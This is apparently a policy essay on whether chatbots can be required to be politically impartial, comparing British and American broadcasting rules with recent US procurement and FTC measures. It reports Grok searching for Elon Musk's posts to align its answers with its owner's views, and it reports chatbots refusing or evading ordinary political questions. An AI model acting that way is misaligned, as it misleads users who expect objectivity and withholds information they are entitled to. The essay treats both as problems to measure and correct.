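Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, makes the fullest case for relying on the market. Zhang argues that enough competition among chatbots, and between chatbots and other information sources such as newspapers and search engines, can reduce the harm from bias and misinformation, and that regulators tend to overreact to new technology. On this view, licences, content bans and rules about training data are unnecessary and may keep out new competitors who would correct the old ones. Zhang does want government to act against concentrated markets, and favours well-designed rules on transparency, audits and tracing AI-generated content.

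This is a stronger proposal than doing nothing, and it avoids having officials decide what balance means, which did so much damage in American broadcasting. But competition corrects a slanted answer only if users can tell it is slanted. A traveller who misses a train because of a chatbot's wrong answer will find out and may switch to another chatbot. If a voter asks about rent control and gets two good arguments instead of three, he will never know, and the developer loses no customers. Competition may even make things worse, since users enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them.

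### Training one model to hold many views

Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to put the whole range of opinion inside one model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of model. An "Overton" model gives all the reasonable answers to a question at once. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. A steerable model can answer from a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would, so if 60% of a country supports a policy, about 60% of the model's answers should support it.

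That last aim is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it would be a strange way to inform citizens. If ten people asked the same question, six might hear that the policy was good and four that it was bad. As in external pluralism, the answers would be balanced only as a group, and chance would decide which one-sided answer each person received.

An Overton answer is closer to what due impartiality requires. Developers can produce one, for example, by training on feedback from people across the political spectrum or by combining the answers of several models with different leanings. It is difficult to decide which views count as reasonable, and Fisher and colleagues show how models can get this wrong. They asked models about 150 political topics and about 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which they thought a direct answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-4o,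 now long out of date, offered a range of views on 99% of the political questions and answered 65% of the rights questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an old model, gave a range of views on 69% of the rights questions and avoided another 17%.

The researchers chose the desired responses themselves and GPT-4o did the labelling, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, the mistake resembles one in the BBC's science coverage. Long lists of views also tire readers, and a user with a simple question may stop after the first view. That view then gets an advantage that counting the views in the answer would not detect.

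## Can governments require AI to be neutral?

Developers have mostly decided for themselves which views a model should give, but the American government has begun to push them towards its own idea of neutrality. It can refuse to buy a model it considers slanted and punish a company that deceives customers about how its chatbot works. It probably can't make a private company balance what its chatbot tells the public, because the Supreme Court has rejected a similar duty for newspapers and spoken against one for social media. Britain's Parliament would have more freedom to impose such a duty but has not done so.

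### What Washington will buy

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

Truth-seeking means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

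Ideological neutrality means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers to serve an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

Trump's main example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. His order covers only government purchases, and it advises officials to be "hesitant" about regulating models that private customers use.

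The order's truth-seeking principle resembles the British duty of due accuracy in news, but its ideological neutrality principle is less like due impartiality than it looks. A British broadcaster must include alternative views on controversial subjects, and leaving them out breaks the rules even if it was unintentional. The order doesn't require a model to include any particular view. It bans only the ideological judgments that developers build in intentionally, so it may not cover a slant that came unintentionally from the training data or the raters.

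Disclosure also excuses more under the American order. A vendor may build in a political judgment as long as users can easily discover it, whereas Ofcom treats a warning that a programme is one person's opinion as helpful but not sufficient.

The only dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which Trump defined broadly. The definition includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which any accuracy rule would forbid, but it also includes "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently because of their race is an empirical question. A nervous vendor might train its model to avoid the evidence, breaking the truth-seeking rule to satisfy the neutrality rule. Ofcom's Code doesn't list any political doctrine as inherently partial, which makes it easier for both sides to accept.

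### From principles to contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually known as M-26-04, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles.

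A vendor must supply at least four things:

- its policy on acceptable uses
- a technical summary of the model, the system or the data
- guides for users
- a way for users to complain about answers

An agency can ask for more if it needs to, for example because the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt, a description of what the filters block, and the results of the vendor's tests for political bias, including those with paired prompts. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would seem to include California's and the European Union's.

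M-26-04 sets no pass mark for any of these tests, so if a vendor reported a poor score, the agency would have to decide whether the model was neutral enough. OMB has therefore created a duty to disclose, and a vendor that refuses to correct a problem could lose the contract. This is more workable than a federal definition of the political centre, but it relies heavily on the judgment of the official who reads the documents.

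The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, found it hard to write a stricter rule. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that a model followed the principles. The June draft dropped "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" that it did, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. No developer can guarantee every answer from a system that chooses its words partly by chance. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies objected to features of the draft, including the principles.

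Will (2026) found in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA's final clause dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most references to the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes the model's answers materially more biased. If the government ends a contract because of a breach, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the order towards removing the model.

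However, the government may still run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, but the shorter version gave them fewer opportunities for "political weaponization".

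A purchasing officer who can suspend a model without first proving a breach has something like the power that the FCC used against ABC, where the threat had an effect before any ruling. The danger is smaller here because a vendor that loses a federal contract can still sell to other customers, whereas a station that loses its licence has to stop broadcasting.

The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October, reminding buyers that the White House directives were mandatory and giving them template contract language they could adapt to the risks of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

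### When is a slanted answer a deceptive one?

The other American measure would apply to chatbots that ordinary people use. In December 2025, another of Trump's executive orders told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law and is separate from the FCC, to write a policy statement. The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal in July 2026 and took comments until the end of the month.

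The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission's argument for applying it to slanted answers has four steps:

1. AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems will pursue the user's objective as accurately as the technology allows.
2. Consumers rely on this. They accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, a figure from the proposal that appears in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).
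3. A reasonable consumer therefore doesn't expect a company to have steered the answers towards an undisclosed aim of its own.
4. A company that does this has misled consumers about something that matters to them, which is deception.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains two limits. Mistakes caused by the technology's limitations don't count as steering, though a company could still be liable for lying about how often they happen. A company can also avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model is designed to do. A sentence deep in the terms of service may not be enough, because it may not change what users expect.

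The theory works well when a company clearly lies. If a company advertised a politically neutral chatbot but secretly instructed it to favour one party, the FTC could call that false advertising without any new policy. The theory is much weaker when a company has only promised to be helpful, since the FTC would then have to infer a promise of political neutrality. The 90% figure doesn't support that inference, because trusting a chatbot's recipe without checking it doesn't show what someone expects the chatbot to say about abortion.

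Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, pointed out that the FTC's earlier AI cases concerned deceptive claims about AI products. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. It compares the proposal to events in 1978, when the FTC proposed limiting advertisements for sugary foods during children's television and Congress cut back its powers. Free-market critics usually object when regulators act before anyone has shown harm, and the FTC's best answer would be to produce a real case.

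"Steering" is also hard to apply to a language model. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems and what "accurate" means. A model trained only to predict text will continue a conspiracy theory as readily as an encyclopedia entry. Developers have to steer it before it gives useful answers, so there is no earlier, truthful version to compare it with.

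Consumer and civil rights groups were more worried about discrimination. The FTC warned that a company that altered its outputs to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's on AI and discrimination, could still be deceiving its customers. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

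Removing a bias can make a system more accurate. In its comment to the FTC, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2026) gave the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended more men than women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that would help an employer who wanted the best candidate. But a correction can also make a factual answer worse, as it did when the image generator drew Vikings of the wrong race. The FTC would have to examine what each change did, and its proposal gives companies little help in predicting the result.

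### Where the American measures stand

| Measure | Whom it affects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | Federal agencies and their vendors | In force |
| M-26-04 | Federal agencies and their vendors | In force until December 2027, unless OMB extends it |
| GSA clause | Companies selling language models through GSA contracts | In force since 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow |
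| FTC policy statement | Companies that market AI to anyone | Apparently still a proposal |

GSA also planned to add its clause to its main catalogue of contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). No agency is publicly known to have cancelled a contract because a model broke the neutrality principle. That is little evidence of how vendors have behaved, since a company that wanted federal business could have changed its model quietly, just as *The View* booked fewer candidates without any ruling against it.

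### Buying, disclosing and balancing

The law can attach conditions to a purchase, require disclosure or require balance. Suppose a company secretly instructs its chatbot to leave out the arguments for rent control.

A federal agency could refuse to buy the chatbot, or insist on a version without the instruction. The company could still give the public the slanted version, but it might not bother to maintain two, so a large customer can change what everybody gets.

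Governments can influence broadcasters without censoring them. British ministers, for example, set the BBC's licence fee and write its charter. American law limits this kind of influence. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public stations that took federal money. The government could choose what its grants paid for, but it could not use a grant to stop a station from airing editorials altogether. By the same reasoning, an agency may specify how its own chatbot answers, but it would have a much weaker legal case for boycotting a company because of what the public version of the chatbot said about the president.

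A duty to disclose would let the company keep its instruction about rent control as long as it told users. Broadcasters have long had such duties. British presenters must declare relevant personal interests, and American stations must say who paid for an advertisement. A duty to disclose is harder to abuse than a duty of balance, because an official can check whether a company has published its system prompt without forming an opinion on rent control.

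Disclosure has limits, though, because a company can't disclose a slant it doesn't know about. Telling users about a slant may also leave most of its influence in place, as the earlier experiment with warnings suggested. The wording of the duty matters too, since a company that must describe its model's ideology has to give an opinion, rather than a fact such as the text of its system prompt. The ACLU cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court ruled against a California law requiring social media companies to report their policies on disputed categories such as hate speech.

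Only a duty of balance would make the company include the missing arguments. It would apply even if nobody had written an instruction and the raters had just disliked rent control. But somebody would have to decide which arguments belonged in the answer, as McKinney's staff had to do for the FCC with tapes and stopwatches. The fairness doctrine's record suggests that some companies would respond by having their chatbots decline to discuss rent control, which would be even-handed but of no use to a tenant.

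None of the American measures requires the chatbots that the public uses to be balanced. The First Amendment is the main reason to doubt that any measure could.

### Why newspapers won and broadcasters lost

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* attacked Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for Florida's legislature, and refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law gave candidates the right to a free reply, printed as prominently as the attack. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law.

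The law's defenders argued that a few companies had come to dominate newspapers and that hardly anyone could afford to start a rival. The justices took this seriously but held that the government could not respond by telling editors what to print. Printing a compulsory reply takes money and space, so editors might avoid controversy to escape having to print one. Even if a reply cost nothing, the law would still interfere with the editors' choice of what to publish.

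Five years earlier, in *Red Lion*, the same court had called the danger that broadcasters would avoid controversy "at best speculative". The *Tornillo* opinion doesn't mention *Red Lion*, so the justices never explained why a duty to print a reply would frighten editors more than a duty to broadcast one would frighten station managers. The best explanation is that stations, unlike newspapers, held licences to use scarce frequencies.

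Chatbots are on the newspapers' side of that line. The better reason for regulating large chatbots was that a few companies have most of the users, but a similar argument lost in *Tornillo*.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could moderate posts. The states passed the laws because their politicians thought the companies silenced conservatives. Texas barred the companies from removing or demoting posts because of the views in them. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But a majority also said that a company makes editorial choices when it selects and arranges posts for a feed, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. The government may not try to "rejigger the expressive realm" by making a private speaker carry views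 the speaker would rather leave out.

This counts against a duty of balance, whose purpose is to change the mix of views. However, the majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to each user's behaviour and follow no standards of the company's own. A chatbot that worked out a user's politics and mirrored them might fall into this undecided category. The case for leaving such a chatbot unregulated is also the weakest, since the user may not know that it is taking sides.

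### Whose speech is an answer?

*Moody* protects a chatbot's developer only if the chatbot's answers, or the choices behind them, count as the developer's expression. The ACLU argues that they often do. It compares a model specification to a social network's content rules, because both set out which kinds of speech a system should produce or exclude. OpenAI's specification, for example, restricts erotica and requires the model to answer factual questions from reliable sources.

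The opposing argument is that nobody at the company chose the words. An editor reads an article before printing it, but a developer sees almost none of its model's answers and often disclaims them. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a company that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful has made an expressive choice.

Courts have not settled whether governments can require AI to be neutral. The ACLU cites rulings from California and Hawaii that protect people who use AI to make their own political content, but those rulings don't show that a chatbot's answer is its developer's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the words of Character.AI's chatbot were speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right could matter more than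 the developer's right to speak, because a user who wants a one-sided essay has an interest in getting it whoever its author is.

A developer's claim is probably strongest where it has made a deliberate choice about politics, such as an instruction to give only libertarian arguments. An unintended slant from the training data looks less like anyone's opinion. This is awkward for the FTC because its theory covers only intentional steering. The more clearly the agency proves that a company meant to promote an ideology, the more the company's conduct resembles editing.

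The ACLU thinks the FTC's AI policy proposal attempts what *Moody* forbids. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

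That reply should succeed when a company has made a specific false promise, but not when the FTC has to decide that an answer about slavery or policing was too ideological and then work backwards to a promise the company broke. There is also reason to doubt that the commission would choose its cases evenly. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in the agency's announcement that the final policy would advance Trump's goals for American dominance in AI. A regulator that describes its work that way will struggle to convince developers that it would pursue a conservative slant as keenly as a liberal one.

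The ACLU accepts that the government can regulate AI when a company uses it to do something other than speak. For example, laws against discrimination apply to the decisions a company makes when it uses a model to screen job applicants or tenants. A ban on racial bias in a hiring tool therefore raises different questions from a rule about how a chatbot discusses race.

### What Ofcom can and cannot do

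Ofcom already regulates some chatbots, though not for impartiality. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect people from illegal content and children from harmful content. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that the Act covers chatbots on services where users share content with each other, chatbots that search several websites, and chatbots that can produce pornography. Other chatbots could fall outside the Act, and in February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

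None of those duties concerns political slant. The closest is the Act's requirement that the largest social networks apply their moderation systems in the same way to "a wide diversity of political opinion". This protects users whose posts a platform might remove, but it doesn't govern how a chatbot answers a question about tax.

The Media Act 2024 goes further for video. It requires Ofcom to write a code for the largest on-demand services, modelled on the Broadcasting Code, and Parliament included due impartiality among the code's aims. These services don't use scarce frequencies, so Parliament has shown that it doesn't consider scarcity essential to requiring impartiality. If a large streaming service showed a news programme written by an AI model, the code could apply. It would not apply to a chatbot that writes text for one user, because a chatbot is not a programme service.

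The European Union doesn't require chatbots to be politically balanced either. Its AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate. That could lead a company to examine a political slant in its service, but the act doesn't define neutrality.

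### Could a British duty survive Article 10?

Britain has no equivalent of *Tornillo*. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and a company could then take its case to the European Court of Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention expressly allows states to license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". It doesn't mention anything like a chatbot, so the government would have to justify a duty of neutrality on chatbots under the ordinary test for restricting speech.

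The law would first have to be clear enough for developers to foresee, with advice if necessary, what they had to do. Due impartiality is vague, but broadcasters can consult decades of guidance and decisions. Developers would start with none and would have to apply the standard to millions of questions they had not seen. Parliament could reduce this problem by having the regulator publish worked examples before any penalties applied.

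The government would also need a legitimate aim. It could rely on the one the Court of Appeal accepted in RT's case, which was the public's interest in hearing competing views before debating and voting. That aim applies at least as well to chatbots as to a channel with a few thousand viewers.

The hard part would be showing that the requirement is proportionate. The High Court found the impartiality rule a modest restriction on RT partly because it did not cover the internet, and a duty on chatbots would begin to extend the restriction there. The government would need evidence that chatbots influence people enough to justify this. Persuasion experiments provide some, although the researchers had told the models to persuade.

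Article 10 also protects the right to receive information. A student who asks a chatbot for the best case against immigration exercises that right more directly than television viewers usually do, because viewers take what the channel sends. A duty to include a rebuttal in every such essay would be difficult to defend. A duty that covered only the most widely used chatbots, and only questions where the user had not asked for a particular side, would be much easier to defend. Parliament would also have to give enforcement to a regulator that ministers could not direct. Otherwise, the courts would have good reason to suspect that the law had an aim other than helping voters hear both sides.

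## Which broadcasting mechanisms could work for a chatbot?

A standard that varies with context, labels on one-sided material and published decisions about hard cases would all work for a chatbot, whether Parliament imposed them or a company adopted them voluntarily. Balance over a series of programmes wouldn't work, because each user sees only their own answers. Complaints would miss most of the problem, since no single user can see a slight lean that runs through millions of conversations. But testers can look for that lean by asking a chatbot the same question a thousand times, which nobody could do with a television presenter.

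### A standard that depends on the request

A chatbot company could vary its impartiality standard with the request, much as Ofcom varies its standard with the programme. It has one advantage over a broadcaster, because a user who types "write a speech for my side of the debate" has already made clear that a one-sided answer is welcome.

Ofcom also considers what the audience expects, which is harder to apply to a chatbot. Ofcom can research the expectations of a channel's viewers, but a chatbot would have to infer each user's from earlier chats. It might then give a conservative a conservative answer to a neutral question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a rule against this, under which a user's writing style can change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can override its objectivity. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports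 that the October 2026 version kept that rule.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the same update added guidance on how memories of past conversations should inform the model's view of what a user wants. The two rules could conflict if the model remembers how the user votes, but not if it remembers only that the user is a nurse who likes short answers. A tester could check for a conflict by giving the model two invented chat histories, one left-wing and one right-wing, and asking the same neutral question after each.

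Ofcom's Code binds every channel it licenses, but a developer's standard may apply only to its own app. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) notes that businesses building products on Claude can have it reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. That is reasonable for a party's campaign tool, but less so for a local newspaper's chatbot if readers can't find out whose standard applies.

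### Why balance over time fails

In Britain, linked programmes can balance each other only because, as Ofcom explains, people who saw the first can probably watch the second. If a chatbot argued for rent control to half its users and against it to the other half, its total output would be balanced, but each user would have heard only one side.

The closest equivalent that works is balance within a single conversation. After writing a one-sided essay, a chatbot can offer to write the opposing one, much as a broadcaster announces a linked programme. But the second part may never happen, as GB News found with its planned Labour programme, and many users will leave once they have what they wanted. The answer to an open question therefore has to be fair on its own.

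### Labels and opinions

British broadcasters must tell viewers at the start when a programme is a personal view. A user who asks a chatbot for a one-sided essay already knows it is one-sided. But if the user posts it online, its readers may not know, and the user can easily delete any label. Labels are more useful when a business has told its chatbot to favour one party, because the chatbot's users have no other way of knowing and the business can display the label permanently.

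Fisher and colleagues also suggest labelling individual answers as biased. They found no existing classifier built to detect political bias, and they warn that a model that analyses its own bias may amplify it. If a company could reliably detect a slanted answer to a neutral question, it would do better to fix the answer than to label it.

British rules limit how far presenters can use regular appearances to promote their own opinions. A popular chatbot is like a presenter who appears on every programme, so it has a stronger reason to keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic trains Claude with the aim that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal from its answers.

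The British ban on owners' opinions could also work for a chatbot. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Such a promise may not be enough, because a chatbot can apparently promote its owner's opinions without being told to. In July 2025, users noticed that when they asked Grok for its opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for posts by Elon Musk, who controlled Grok's maker, xAI. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in Grok's system prompt. xAI said the model had looked for the company's or Musk's views to align with them, and it rewrote the prompt to stop this.

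### A right of reply without an audience

The American personal attack rule let Fred Cook reply on the station that had broadcast an attack on him, where some of the same listeners might hear him. When a chatbot makes a false claim about someone, usually only one user reads it and the person it describes never finds out. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck learned from a screenshot in 2024 that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6 riot. He sued, and in August 2025 Meta settled and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. He got far more than a right of reply, but the settlement did nothing for other people the chatbot may have defamed.

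A chatbot can at least include the substance of a reply, as Ofcom tells newsrooms to consider doing. If it describes allegations against a politician, it can include the politician's published response. The company that runs the chatbot can also let people report false statements about themselves and publish how quickly it corrects them. Corrections would improve later answers but wouldn't reach people who had read the earlier ones.

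### When a chatbot declines to answer

The FCC hardly enforced the fairness doctrine's duty to cover controversial issues, so a cautious station manager could avoid trouble by dropping a subject. Chatbot developers have a similar incentive, because a slanted answer is more likely to become a news story than a polite refusal. In March 2024 Google announced that it would restrict the election questions Gemini answered. The caution was understandable in a year of many elections, but it meant that Gemini sent users to Google's search engine even for basic facts.

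Refusal can also be a form of bias. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model treats two sides differently if it declines requests from one side more often, even if each refusal looks neutral. They add that refusals could stop members of a minority from learning their rights. OpenAI's bias test penalises unjustified refusals. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the company's February 2025 specification included a guideline that no topic is off limits, apart from safety restrictions.

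In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3% and Grok 4 almost none. These figures suggest that a duty to answer would be easier to enforce on chatbots than the duty the FCC imposed on stations, because a tester can send a chatbot a thousand political questions and count the refusals on each side.

Developers could respond by replacing refusals with evasive answers. A model asked how much of a budget should go to schools might reply with the ages of the pupils. Fisher and colleagues call this avoidance and treat it as a separate technique. Testers therefore have to check whether the model answered the question as well as whether it replied.

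### Elections

Britain bars candidates from presenting programmes during an election or just before one, and the American equal time rule lets candidates claim airtime comparable to an opponent's. Equal time makes little sense in a chatbot, because someone who asks when a candidate's rally starts doesn't want a paragraph about each opponent. But if the user asks who is standing, the answer should include everyone on the ballot.

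Stricter checks on facts would transfer better. Peters and colleagues cite research that found up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during Britain's 2024 general election. They warn that a model may describe outdated party positions because parties change them after its training data ends. Before an election, a company could give its chatbot the current manifestos and candidate lists, test its answers about every party, and avoid changing its political instructions in the final weeks except to correct errors. A global company would need an election calendar and local knowledge to do this, because an election is nearly always approaching somewhere.

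### What to keep instead of a recording

British television channels must keep recordings for 60 days and radio stations for 42, so that Ofcom can check what they broadcast. Chatbot companies keep logs, but letting a regulator search people's political conversations would be a serious invasion of privacy. Users could instead volunteer their own conversations. The company could also keep the exact model, system prompt and settings, so that an inspector could ask a user's question again.

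An inspector who asks a chatbot the same question as a user might not get the same answer, because chance and the user's history affect the response. But by asking hundreds of times, the inspector could see how often the model gives a slanted answer, which a recording of one conversation can't show.

The company would have to keep old models for longer than 60 days. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. Ofcom took 14 weeks just to decide that the Sunak programme broke the rules, and the legal challenge to that decision took far longer. The retention period should start when the company withdraws the model, so that investigators can still test it.

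### What complaints can't show

Suppose that ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each get one political answer a week, and that one such answer in 10,000 is slanted.

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000 slanted answers a week

That is about 6.2 million a year, yet the average user would wait 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years, to receive one. These assumptions are illustrative, since many users never ask about politics and others ask every day. The rate of one in 10,000 matches OpenAI's ceiling for answers on all subjects, not just politics.

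Now suppose that one in 100 people who get a slanted answer complains, which makes 1,200 justified complaints a week. People committed to one side often see fair reports as hostile, so also suppose that one in 10,000 people who get a fair answer complains. That adds almost 120,000 unjustified complaints, so about 99% of all complaints would be unjustified.

Even justified complaints wouldn't show whether the model leaned one way. If 120,000 slanted answers were split evenly between left and right, the company would have a quality problem, but if they all favoured the same party, it would have a political one. A user who sees one bad answer can't tell which. A milder lean would be even harder to spot. If every answer about tax put one party's argument first and gave it a few more words, nobody would have much to complain about, but everyone who asked about tax would get a slanted answer.

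A random sample of a million political answers would contain about 100 slanted ones, barely enough for an auditor to tell a 60–40 split from an even one. Software would have to grade most of the answers, and even an unusually good grader that wrongly flagged only 1% of fair answers would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of the pairs they both graded. Human raters in a similar exercise disagreed 15% of the time.

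Paired prompts are a better way to find a common lean, because a few thousand pairs can show that a model regularly treats the two sides differently, but they will usually miss rare failures. Companies can also monitor their own systems. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Those flags may have had nothing to do with politics, but a company could monitor for political patterns in the same way.

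### Published decisions

Complaints would still help a company discover kinds of slant that its tests had missed, and published decisions could make its standard clearer. For many of its rules, Ofcom lists past programmes that complied as well as ones that didn't. For example, it cleared a 2017 LBC phone-in presented by Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, and a producer thinking of booking a politician can read why.

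Developers have something similar to Ofcom's published decisions. OpenAI's specification includes short examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, and OpenAI compares it to a constitution that still needs interpretation and explicit rulings. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Ofcom's decisions are more useful for those cases because they concern real programmes that somebody was prepared to defend. Every quarter, a developer could publish a few dozen disputed answers, with the users' consent, along with each complaint and the developer's ruling and reasons. Outsiders could then check whether the developer treated the left and the right consistently.

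### Rent control, asked three ways

A user might ask a chatbot neutrally, "Should my city introduce rent control?" To give a defensible answer, the chatbot should first explain that the term covers everything from a rent freeze to a cap on annual increases, because the effects differ. It should then give the evidence, such as a study by the economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian of San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Tenants in those buildings were more likely to stay in their homes, but the affected landlords cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%. The chatbot should also say that most economists expect strict controls to reduce supply, and that there is more doubt about mild caps that exempt new buildings. Finally, it should describe the conflict of values, partly between protecting people who already have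 a home and helping those who are looking for one, without recommending a policy.

A loaded version of the question might be, "Why do greedy landlords get to block rent control when it obviously keeps homes affordable?" The answer should explain who opposes rent control and why, including landlords' financial interest and some opponents' worries about housing supply. It should add that rent control can keep homes affordable for existing tenants while raising rents for others. It should do this without adopting the word "greedy" or lecturing the user about it. A user who asks why politicians push rent control when it "obviously ruins cities" should get an equally patient correction.

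If the user asks for an essay in favour of rent control, the chatbot should write a good one. The essay can emphasise the tenants who kept their homes and leave out the fall in rental supply, as any advocate would. It can't claim that supply increased, because a one-sided essay still has to be truthful. The essay doesn't need to include a rebuttal, though the chatbot can offer to write the opposing essay. The chatbot should put the same effort into an essay against rent control if a user asks for one.

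### MMR and autism, asked three ways

The answer to the neutral question "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" is no. A defensible reply gives that answer in its first sentence and then presents the evidence, which is better than giving each side equal space. For example, Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found no increased risk. The reply can add that the scare began with a 1998 paper about 12 children, which *The Lancet* later retracted, and that the vaccine does have side effects, such as fever.

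Official statements aren't always a reliable guide to what is settled. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, changed its website to say studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. A chatbot that simply followed official bodies might have started hedging that day, although the evidence on the MMR vaccine hadn't changed. A chatbot should report the agency's position to anyone who asks about it and explain why the studies point away from a link.

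A loaded version might be, "Why are doctors hiding the fact that MMR causes autism?" The chatbot should correct the premise first, because explaining doctors' motives would accept it. It can then explain that the belief is understandable because parents often notice the signs of autism at about the age when children have the vaccine. According to its release notes, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false premises.

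The one-sided essay is the hardest of these requests. OpenAI's rule that explicit instructions can override objectivity seems to favour writing it, since the user knows what they asked for, but other parents may read it. A defensible response sets out the campaigners' arguments, attributes them, and explains what is wrong with each. That is enough for a nurse preparing to talk to worried parents, and much less useful to someone who wants to spread the claim. If the user instead wants an essay against compulsory vaccination, the chatbot should write it as willingly as the essay on rent control, because parents' freedom is a question of values.

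### How this compares with Fisher's eight techniques

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate political neutrality. Most have a close parallel in broadcasting.

| Technique | What it involves | Closest parallel in broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Dropping a controversial subject |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | Mentioning a subject but skipping the dispute |
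| Reasonable pluralism | Giving all the reasonable views | An appropriately wide range of views |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer | A signposted personal view |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating users and similar topics alike | One set of rules for all parties |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's bias | A partisan channel |
| System transparency | Disclosing a model's leanings | A presenter's declaration of interests |
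| Neutrality through diversity | Offering many models with different biases | External pluralism |

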